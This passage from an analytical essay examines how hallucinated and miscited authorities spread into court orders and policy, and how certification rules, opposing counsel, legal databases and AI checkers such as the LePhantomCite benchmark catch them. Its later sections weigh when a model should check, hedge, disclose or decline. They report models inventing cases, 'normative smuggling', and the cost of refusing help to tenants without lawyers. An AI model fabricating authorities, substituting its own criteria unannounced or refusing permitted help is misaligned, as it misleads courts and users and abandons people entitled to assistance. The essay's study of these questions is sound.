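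Greenberg then simulated what would have happened if everyone who made the claim had also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities. This means that scientists' confidence in the claim came largely from what they chose to cite, though it doesn't prove that the claim was false.

### How qualifications get lost

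Greenberg also traced a narrower claim, that the protein builds up before other damage appears. An early paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come first, with no new experiment in between. In all, 27 papers made some version of the claim. Of the 37 citations they gave as support, nine were to papers that did not address timing.

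A better-known example is a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioid painkillers, and reported that addiction was rare. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives the main results of a 2017 study by Leung and colleagues of how later writers used the letter. Of the letter's 608 citations, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin came on the market.

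The letter may have been accurate. A few days of morphine under a nurse's supervision is different from months of pills at home, and readers could tell from the word "hospitalised" which of these the data covered. A citation checker would have confirmed that the letter existed and that the journal and page number were correct. To catch the error, someone would have had to read the letter, which takes about a minute, and notice what the paper citing it had left out.

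According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries about addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on patient care and see it as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. Their view seems more plausible, since companies with a product to sell would presumably have found another reference if the letter had not existed.

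These examples became famous because they went badly wrong, so they may exaggerate how often claims lose their hedges. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two statistics through 3,693 documents, including reports from the World Bank and the United Nations. The statistics were that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. A hedged claim such as "up to 40%" became a statement of fact in 9% of the citation chains, but the reverse happened almost as often, in about 8%.

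A far more common problem was that the chain of citations ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. This happened in about 80% of the chains for the crop figure and 60% for the water figure. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the two numbers contained original data.

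The most cited source for both figures was Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and its compilers have carried the same values forward since 1995. Puy and colleagues suspect that people cite Aquastat more for its standing in the field than for what its data can support. Using a wider range of models and datasets, they estimated that irrigation's share could be anywhere from 18% to 50% for grain and from 45% to 90% for water. The familiar numbers fall within those ranges and may be roughly right. The World Bank has nevertheless used the 70% figure to argue that farmers will have to give up water to cities and industry, and the case for that policy might be weaker if the true share were 45%.

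### Corrections that don't reach the copies

A source has no list of the documents that later rely on it, so a correction to the source doesn't automatically reach the people who used it. In 2017, the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a warning to the 1980 letter, noting that others had cited it "heavily and uncritically". People who read one of the hundreds of papers that cite the letter won't see the warning unless they look up the letter itself.

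*Propagation of errors in citation networks* describes a case from cell biology. *Nature* published a paper in December 2012 and retracted it in February 2014, after other groups failed to reproduce the results. In September 2015, one of its senior authors still listed the paper on a personal website without mentioning the retraction. The US National Institutes of Health had offered to license an invention based on the paper, and the researchers who followed the case found no sign that it had withdrawn the offer. Two later papers suggested that the original results might have been right. People who had copied the finding could have missed both the retraction and the reasons to doubt it.

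Corrections work better when someone has a reason to watch for errors. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference and reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the dental article's authors said that a language model had suggested the garbled reference. Cabanac got the alert because the fake reference carried his name. *Marriage of Twigg* had no author, judge or lawyer who could have noticed that it was fake when people began to cite it.

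### What AI adds

The clearest change is that there are now more faulty documents that could start the process. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Retraction would be too harsh for many of them, since one invented reference among forty doesn't make a sound experiment false, but the fake reference stays available for others to copy.

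Naddaf and Quill's estimate for 2025 is much higher. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from all subjects, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 of these, or about one in 62 of all those screened, had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. At that rate, more than 110,000 publications from the whole year would have such a reference. The two samples differ in subject and in how the researchers looked for fakes, so the rise within Topaz's data is better evidence of a trend than the difference between the two rates. Topaz doesn't attribute every fake reference to AI, though.

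If fake references become more common, more of them will not necessarily become entrenched, because readers who often come across them may start to check. Alison Johnston, who edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, using checks she had not made before 2025.

AI may also make people's errors more alike. Two lawyers who research a question separately make partly independent mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each lawyer independently gets it right 70% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. But if both ask the same model and it gives everyone the same answer, the figure stays at 70%. A judge who doesn't know they used the same model will be too confident when both sides agree.

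*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this kind of uniformity *monoculture*. It mainly discusses terms that have several legitimate meanings, such as "hate speech", where models might settle on one. In one of its examples, models asked to name prominent people converge on the same small set in different languages. Models can also share false legal claims. In Demir's test, all six text-generating models fell for the same substitute holding, but that was one item with one tempting wrong answer. When a model invents a case, chance affects which words it produces, so two users may well get different inventions. Shared misreadings of real cases therefore seem more likely than shared inventions, and harder to notice. For now this is only a plausible mechanism, and its effect on actual litigation still needs to be measured.

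The third possible change is that AI models take in the official text. Judgments and regulations are public, developers train models on public text, and search tools retrieve it. Once a judge signs an order containing an invented case, a model with a search tool could find the order on a court's website and cite it as support. A verification program that only checks whether a case appears in other legal documents would then count the invented case as confirmed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related risk, *interpretive lock-in*, in which people reuse a model's first interpretation until it becomes the default. Their example is researchers who treat a model's labels as the correct answers in test datasets.

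Training could have a similar effect. Models struggle most with facts that are rare in their training text, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. A false case that appears in a brief, an order and several articles is no longer rare, so a model might learn to repeat it reliably. But most of what people have written about *Twigg* since March 2026 presumably describes it as fake, and a model trained on those articles may be better at rejecting it. Inventions that nobody has exposed are the greater danger. This mechanism is also plausible, and the case for it depends on how developers filter their data and how search tools rank what they find.

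### Have courts followed invented precedents?

In one sense, trial courts adopted such errors in their orders against Torres and Hannah Payne. The link to AI is firmer in Payne's case, because the prosecutor admitted using AI.

The error would spread further if a second court, in a different dispute, relied on such a ruling for the invented point. Other litigants reportedly cited Judge Neals's opinion in New Jersey before he withdrew it, but the lawyer who told him so did not report that any judge had agreed with them.

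All of these were trial court rulings, which other judges were free to ignore. A published appeals court opinion would be more dangerous, because lower courts would have to follow its holding even after learning that a case cited in support of it was invented. The damage would also be hard to trace. Later judges would cite the opinion rather than the invented case, just as judges cited the Supreme Court rather than *Psychology Today* for "frightening and high", so a search of their rulings for the invented case's name would find nothing.

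## How errors are caught before adoption and corrected afterwards

The best time to catch an invented case is while it is still in a draft, because it is hard to find once it is in a published opinion. At the draft stage, the signer can delete it in seconds, and nobody has relied on it yet. The signer also knows things that later readers can't see, such as which passages AI wrote and what the client said. But a fluent draft gives the signer little reason to doubt any particular line, and people without a lawyer may not know that AI models invent cases.

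### What signers have to certify

Many courts now require people who sign filings to state that they have checked them. In November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit published a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, the court can strike a document that breaks the rule, treat the affected issue as waived or dismiss the appeal. Some of these penalties fall mainly on the client, who can lose an argument because the lawyer didn't read a case.

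The wording of these promises varies. Florida's filers must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, according to *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026). A hurried filer might take that to mean only that the name, number and page are right. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), issued by a Georgia trial judge, covers misrepresented sources too. It requires anyone who uses AI on a brief or proposed order to name the tool and swear, under penalty of perjury, that each citation exists "as cited and for the proposition cited".

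A disclosure duty that applies only to people who used AI misses those who relied on AI output without knowing it. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* didn't know that AI had produced their outline, so they would have had nothing to disclose. A federal district judge in Colorado narrows this gap with the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, which requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign the certificate.

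The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated", whether or not anyone used AI. Signers would also vouch that the filing isn't groundless, but only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The promise about citations has no such qualification, so an honest mistake would apparently still break it, though judges would have to keep penalties proportionate. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Demir still described it as a proposal later that month. The State Bar of California has also proposed, but not yet adopted, a duty for lawyers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurate.

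These rules apply to people who file papers in court. A trade association that comments on a regulation, or a consultancy that writes a report for a ministry, doesn't have to sign these certificates.

### Whether certificates and sanctions work

No published study seems to have compared error rates before and after a court adopted a certification rule. The evidence on sanctions is mostly discouraging. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana that raised its penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and they describe sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied.

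Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026. According to Henderson, Charlotin attributes the fall partly to greater awareness of hallucinations, which well-publicised fines have presumably helped to raise. But the count doesn't show how much of the fall is due to fines and how much to better models.

Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's rule to find out, by comparing that court's filings with those of other federal appeals courts before and after January 2027. They would have to audit a random sample of briefs, because if they counted only the errors that judges mention, a rule that made clerks check more carefully could appear to increase errors.

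Certificates probably help most with people who didn't know that AI invents cases, since they can learn it from the form. They probably help least with lawyers who sign without reading, because those lawyers already promise that their citations are sound when they sign a filing, and they can break a second promise just as easily.

### What opposing lawyers look for

Lawyers have no general duty to check the other side's filings for errors, but judges increasingly expect them to. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in the case of a woman who sued a landowner and the city after tripping on a loose brick. Her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misrepresented the law in ten other places. Neither defendant's lawyer told the court. When the judges asked why, the city's lawyer said she had focused on the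 part of the brief about the city.

Both defendants won anyway, which helps explain the silence. A lawyer with a strong case can win without looking up the other side's weaker authorities, and the client pays for any time spent on them. Opponents are therefore good at catching errors that threaten them, such as a false statement about the facts of the case, but much less reliable at catching others. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a 2026 federal appeal, about half the cases cited in a brief either didn't exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. The judges discovered this themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

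### Judges and their staff

A law clerk has no stake in which side wins and can usually search the commercial databases. A clerk who researches the question from scratch may notice a decisive case that both sides left out. But the clerk knows only the facts the parties supplied, and busy courts rely on briefs to avoid doing this research themselves.

Errors that start in a judge's own chambers need a different check. Demir notes that since September 2025, California has required its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

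Judges also decide which evidence a jury may hear. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it is unclear whether the rule covers AI output presented without an expert, such as a facial recognition match offered by a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a Rule 707 to cover such output. The party offering it would have to show that it helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this.

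The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the draft rule. Some commenters had argued that there was not yet a problem to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that evidence the rule would cover already appears in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The rule would do little about false citations, because a precedent in a brief is legal argument, not evidence, and Hancock's declaration on deepfakes came from an expert, whom Rule 702 already covers.

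### What automated checkers catch

Software could check every citation, either before filing or when the document reaches the court. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI does this. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022. Half of those contain planted errors of the five kinds described earlier. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and only 42 of them are correct. Five models searched 390 of the excerpts for errors, once without tools and once as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

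*Recall* is the share of the real errors that a checker flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The *F1 score* combines the two and stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had the highest recall, catching 84.4% of the errors with search tools and 58.2% without them. But its precision with search tools was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, and its F1 score was 55.0%. The researchers also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8. It caught only 62.8% of the errors, but its precision of 76.1% gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%. A lawyer who is afraid of missing a fake might still prefer GPT-5.

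GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation and every mismatched case name, 95.2% of the misquotes and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings. It caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The perfect score for non-existent citations probably overstates GPT-5's ability, because the researchers made these fakes by inventing law reports, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Citations that a model makes up usually name a real law report and look much more plausible.

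The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. But the agent did find over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

### Why false alarms multiply when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. Real drafts contain far fewer, so a flag in a real draft is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose a checker flags 84.4% of wrong citations, as GPT-5 did, and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the expected results of checking 1,000 citations from each of three sources, using the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

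| Source of the citations | Wrong citations | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LePhantomCite (24.6% wrong) | 246 | 208 | 75 | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 drafts (6.57% wrong) | 66 | 55 | 93 | 37.2% |
| Best GPT-4o drafts (1.23% wrong) | 12 | 10 | 99 | 9.5% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but as errors become rarer, it has fewer to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake. GPT-5 itself probably flags more than 10% of correct citations, because its precision on the benchmark was well below 73%.

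Such a checker can still be useful despite its low precision. In the last row, a lawyer who looks up only the flagged citations reads 109 cases instead of 1,000 and finds ten of the twelve errors. But a court that treated each flag as an accusation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

### The paywall problem

Some false alarms occur because the checker can't access the case. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' online records system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. The LePhantomCite test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

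GPT-5 did better partly because it confirmed some of the citations by finding other opinions that cited the same case. This shortcut fails once a court has cited an invented case in an opinion.

Page numbers are a particular problem because the official ones come from commercial publishers. Almost a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post about the same research, gives GPT-5's recall on wrong page references as 18.2%, while the paper gives 52.8%. Both attribute the poor result to missing information. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a later court has overruled a case.

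Canada has fewer of these difficulties. The bodies that regulate its lawyers fund CanLII, a free database with nearly all court judgments since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal said that "a simple search" there is enough to check whether a case exists. An American without a lawyer may have to swear that every citation is sound without an affordable way to check. Under Emadi's order, neither lack of technical expertise nor lack of time is an excuse.

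### Recognising that no authority fits

Checking is harder when every case offered is real but none supports the point. Demir tested this with the holding-picking task described earlier, using the 5,314 test passages in CaseHOLD, a larger dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each passage comes with five holdings, including the real one. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the real holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

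The right answer in those items was "none of these", but the six text-generating models picked a holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of them. Demir also tested four *decision models*, a new kind that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items.

Jev's caution also led it to reject all the holdings in 26.2% of the items that did contain the right one, while no text-generating model did so in more than 8%. Jev doesn't seem to have more legal knowledge than Gemini. Users can make a decision model more or less cautious by changing the probability at which it answers "none of these". But when Demir set the four models to reject correct holdings as rarely as Gemini did, Gemini was still better at detecting that the right one was missing.

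Using two models together worked better. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only when Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong holdings fell to 9.4% of items, and the share of correct answers hardly changed (78.0% instead of 78.5%). But the share of items sent to a person needlessly, when the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost of running the first.

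Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup. Demir calls this ratio k and calculates a total for each option as k × wrong citations + unnecessary lookups. The total is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair, so the pair is better if k is more than about 1.1. Demir knows of no study that has measured k, but it is surely much higher than that in a court filing, because a lookup takes a few minutes and a wrong citation can make a client lose the case.

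Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than it looks. The check missed about half of Gemini's wrong answers because pplx-decider had chosen the same wrong option out of six. Two models with independent errors would rarely choose the same wrong option. Demir and Canbaz found more variety among the seven models they tested on claims about New York opinions. Of the 3,396 claims, 290 were misjudged by at least three models, but only eight were misjudged by all seven. A larger and more varied panel might therefore catch more errors than a pair.

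Even when given the opinion, the seven models accepted 15.4% of the claims it didn't support, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. They sometimes relied on legal information from outside the opinion. One claim said a case was about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The opinion never uses those words, but it cites the section of New York's traffic law that defines this offence. The benchmark counts the claim as unsupported, but most models accepted it, and many lawyers would probably agree with them. Relying on outside information is dangerous, though, when a brief cites a case for a rule that is good law but comes from another source.

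### Correcting an error after adoption

If the error gets past all these checks, the authority has to correct its own text. A court can *vacate* an order, which cancels its legal effect. This works best when the trial court must then decide the question again, as in Hannah Payne's case, because the new reasoning can't rely on the invented law. But vacating an order is disruptive, since people may already have acted on it.

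A court can instead reissue the order with the mistakes removed and the result unchanged. That is enough for a wrong page number, but not when a removed case was a main reason for the decision, because the result then has less support than the judge believed. The judge should at least explain why the remaining authorities are sufficient, and a party should be able to argue that they aren't.

If a court removes the original version of a corrected order, as Judge Wingate did with his restraining order, people who have already quoted it can't tell which passages changed, and an appeals court may struggle to judge whether the errors affected the outcome. It is safer to leave the old order on the docket, mark every page as superseded, and list the corrections in the new one. However, someone may then cite the old text, or software may copy it without the warning.

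In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations famous, Judge Kevin Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example, with a watermarked warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both copied the full text of the fake opinion into their databases and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within days, both services had replaced the text with an image, which people can read but software can't easily link or search.

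### How legal databases mark invented cases

Both companies now put a notice above any decision they know discusses invented or misrepresented authorities. They leave the citations in the text, because the text is part of the official record, but try not to link them. Sometimes a fake case has had the same volume and page number as a real one, and the database has linked readers to the real case. To prevent this, Lexis is introducing a system that isolates suspect citations. It also plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it, such as a fictional quotation or holding.

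By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put its notice on 889 decisions and Westlaw had put its own on 797. The example of *Varghese* suggests that a fake case does little further harm once a court has exposed it. Other courts have cited the *Mata* ruling, which exposed *Varghese*, more than 250 times, but only one has cited *Varghese* itself, as a warning when it disciplined a lawyer.

The notices are less suited to errors that a court has adopted. Westlaw states in its version that the unverified citations "are not attributable to the Court". That is true when a judge quotes a lawyer's fake case to condemn it, but it would be false above the order against Torres, where the court relied on *Twigg*. If nobody has realized that a case is invented, the decision relying on it has no notice. The citation may lack a link, but a reader could easily mistake that for a gap in the database.

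## Whether a model should be more careful when an authority may adopt its work

Lawyers, clerks and databases can check a draft only after a model has written it. If the model took more care, fewer errors would reach them, and extra care seems most worthwhile when a court or agency may adopt the text. But some ways of being more careful would make the model much less useful.

### Four kinds of caution

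Suppose a tenant asks a model to draft a motion to stop an eviction. The model produces a case that seems to fit, but it isn't sure the court's holding supports the motion.

The model could *check more* by looking up the case and reading the relevant passage. This uses computing time, makes the user wait, and may require a database fee. If the case does support the tenant, the model can state the point in the motion without qualification. But the opinion may be behind a paywall, and models sometimes misread an opinion even when they have the full text.

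A model could claim less, for example by writing that a court "considered" the question instead of "held" in the tenant's favour. This weakens the argument, because a judge may read the softer wording as an admission that the point is doubtful. Softer wording also doesn't help if the case doesn't exist.

A model could disclose what it hasn't checked. A list of unread cases takes little effort to write, but the user still has to check them. The disclosure has to be specific to be useful, such as a note identifying which two of twenty citations the model hasn't read, so that the user knows where to start. People will soon stop reading a general warning about mistakes if it ends every reply.

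The model could also *decline*, which can mean anything from leaving a gap where a citation should go to refusing to write the motion. When Hancock gave GPT-4o bullet points containing "[cite]", it could have kept the marker, and the court might then have accepted his declaration on deepfakes. Refusing to write the motion does far more harm, because the tenant then has nothing to file or turns to a less careful tool.

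### How sure a model has to be

Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to decline. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining gains nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, c is 1 and the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold is 90% if c is 9 and 99% if c is 99. The common tests that score an abstention like a wrong answer set both c and the threshold to 0.

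A high threshold protects people only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time. If c is 1, it still gains 0.8 per answer on average. If c is 99, it loses 9 per answer, although it seems to meet the threshold.

The ratio k in Demir's study, the relative penalty for a wrong citation, plays a similar role to c. At k = 1, a cheap decision model alone did nearly as well as anything else. At k = 5, combining two models was always better. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. A research tool that cautious would return more than half of its questions to the lawyer and save much less time than one that answers nearly all of them.

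The threshold rule also assumes there is a right answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for "sex acts", because a state law banned books that depict them. People can reasonably disagree about which passages count, and a model can be very confident in one reading even when the others aren't wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *normative smuggling* when a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and the result looks neutral. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. A careful model would at least tell the district which meaning it used and what the alternatives were.

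### When a check is worth its cost

Declining is wasteful if the model can find out the answer. A check is worthwhile when

e × s × L > K

Here e is the chance that the claim is wrong, s is the chance that the error survives all later checks, L is the loss if it does, and K is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that the check always catches the error. If it catches only a share r of errors, the left-hand side must be multiplied by r. The rule also leaves out the cost of errors that somebody else catches later, such as the $31,100 that two law firms had to pay in *Lacey v. State Farm*, so it understates the value of checking early.

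Suppose a model is 95% confident in a citation, and looking it up costs $2 (both numbers are invented). One user wants a private note to help them understand the law, and another wants a proposed order for a judge to sign.

| Invented example | Private note | Proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the citation is wrong (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the error survives later checks (s) | 80% | 20% |
| Loss if it survives (L) | $20 | $20,000 |
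| Expected loss without a check (e × s × L) | $0.80 | $200 |
| Cost of looking it up (K) | $2 | $2 |
| Gain from a correct citation | $10 | $100 |
| Expected cost of an error relative to that gain (c = s × L / gain) | 1.6 | 40 |
| Confidence threshold, c/(1 + c) | 62% | 98% |

The model can put the citation in the note without looking it up, but it should look it up before putting it in the order. If it can't access the case, its 95% confidence is below the order's threshold of 98%, so it should leave the citation out of the order and mark the gap.

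An error in the order is less likely to survive than one in the note, because more people read the order. But if it does survive, the loss is a thousand times larger. It would make sense for the model to skip the check only if later readers missed fewer than one error in 500.

Much depends on L, and therefore on whose losses count. A lawyer who files a fake case may lose a client and pay a fine, but the other side may have to pay for an appeal, and strangers may rely on the ruling. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should choose how cautious it is, because the stakes differ between users, cases and courts. This argument is convincing for losses the firm bears, but less so for losses that fall on an opponent who had no say in the choice of tool. A user who bears only part of the loss from an error has a reason to set c too low, so it may be better for developers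 to set a minimum level of caution and let users raise it.

### Should an adviser consider the stakes at all?

Philosophers of science had this argument about scientists in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. If Rudner is right, scientists cannot handle this risk without making value judgments. The threshold c/(1 + c) expresses the same idea in numbers, and choosing c is the value judgment.

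Richard Jeffrey disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and how bad a mistake would be depends on the decision. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe may be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children. On this view, a model should report a probability, such as 80%, and let the lawyer or official decide what to do. The model then doesn't have to predict where its text will end up, and the value judgments stay with people who can be held accountable for them.

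Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has to accept that 80% is the right number, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of belief requires accepting a hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make judgment calls long before they arrive at a probability. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous, and a reader can't see this from the final risk estimate. A model makes similar choices when it decides how long to search for a legal case, or whether a passage that half supports a claim counts as support. If it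 then reports that the claim is 80% likely to be true, that number partly reflects those choices.

Jeffrey's reply has another problem when a text passes through several hands, because people often drop the qualifications. In another invented example, a model is 70% sure of a claim, and relying on it wrongly would cost an agency nine times what relying on it correctly would gain. If the officials see the 70%, they won't rely on the claim yet, but they may look into it, which is worth 0.5 on average. If someone drops the number on the way, they will treat the claim as established and lose 2 on average, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. If q is the chance that someone drops the number, reporting the claim is better than leaving it out only when

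0.5 × (1 − q) > 2 × q

which means that q has to be below 20%. By this standard, Jeffrey's advice might work for the irrigation statistics, whose hedges disappeared in 9% of the citation chains. It would fail for the 1980 letter on opioids, since 81% of its citations left out that the patients were in hospital.

It is particularly hard to keep a probability attached to a claim in a legal document. A judge may be 70% sure that a precedent applies, but the order will normally just apply it, and no lawyer would put "70%" next to a case in a brief. Jeffrey's advice therefore suits the model's conversation with its user, who can ask what the number means, much better than it suits the document. The model could tell the lawyer that it is 70% sure of a case, but write "authority needed" in the draft until someone has read the case. People can delete a hedge without changing the rest of the sentence,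 but a judge would probably notice if an order still contained that placeholder.

### The signer's responsibility

The lawyer signs the brief, and a court can fine the lawyer but not the model. One could conclude that the model should write what the lawyer asks for and leave the checking to the lawyer, whose duty it is.

But even when one person has a duty to check, others still need to be careful. Law firm partners who sign junior lawyers' drafts still expect the junior lawyers to have read the cases. The lawyer also knows the client and the court, while the model may have some indication of which citations are doubtful. Demir makes a similar point about checking software, which can direct a lawyer's reading to the answers most likely to be wrong.

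A more serious worry is that signers may check less if models become more reliable. If a model makes half as many errors but readers become twice as likely to miss each one, just as many get through. This is a reason for a model to list its specific doubts instead of reassuring the user that it has been careful. Models should still be careful, because signers already miss many of the errors that careless models make.

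### Unknown destinations and false purposes

A model seldom has enough information to tell where its text will be used. The blogger who wrote about *Marriage of Twigg* probably didn't expect a family court to sign an order that relied on it. But when a user asks for a proposed order and supplies a case number and the judge's name, the request makes it clear that a judge may sign the text.

When a model doesn't know whether an authority will adopt its work, it can estimate the probability. Given the numbers in the table, it should look up the citation in the private note if there is more than about a 0.6% chance that the user will turn the note into a proposed order. It can also ask the user, but it shouldn't do so routinely, because most requests have nothing to do with courts or agencies.

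Users can also lie about a document's purpose. A lawyer in a hurry could call a real brief a law school exercise to get a confident draft. How much this matters depends on what the model does differently for a court filing. Honest users have little reason to lie if the model looks up more cases, because they get a better brief. But if it refuses to help, they get nothing, and people will soon learn to present their briefs as schoolwork.

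The model also doesn't have to treat every statement about a text's purpose the same way. It can believe a user who says that a text is for a court, because if that's false, the model has only wasted a few lookups. If a user says that a motion naming real parties is only an exercise, wrongly believing them could do much more harm, so the model has good reason to check the citations anyway.

### People without lawyers

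Caution can also deny help to people who have no alternative. Lou and Shin report that 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 involved at least one party without a lawyer. In New York's eviction proceedings, 98% of tenants had no lawyer in 2013. If a model refuses to help one of these tenants, the tenant probably won't hire a lawyer, and may miss a deadline or not respond. A right answer is therefore worth more to the tenant than to a law firm, so c is lower for the tenant.

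But errors may also harm these people more, because they are less able to notice a mistake. Lou and Shin add that they may trust a wrong answer more because an AI gave it, especially if it confirms a mistaken belief they have about the law. Both the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are larger for a tenant than for a firm, so it is unclear whether c should be higher or lower for the tenant.

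The most valuable precaution a model can take is to look up any case it cites, because a tenant without a lawyer cannot do that work at all. Disclosure is less useful to the tenant than to a lawyer, since a tenant who learns that a case needs checking may have no affordable way to check it. Declining to help hurts people without lawyers most, because they have no other source of help.

People without lawyers may also lose relatively little if their filings claim less. US courts generally read such filings generously, so a motion with clear facts and one statute that the model has read may do better than one with six uncertain precedents. Presenting the facts better can also help a lot. Lou and Shin describe an experiment in which ordinary people and trained lawyers drafted claims for a mock online court from the same facts. The ordinary people were worse at including the legally relevant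 details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim generally rated their claims lower. A model can therefore improve a tenant's motion without citing more cases, by asking when the rent was paid and what the landlord wrote back.

### One standard for every setting

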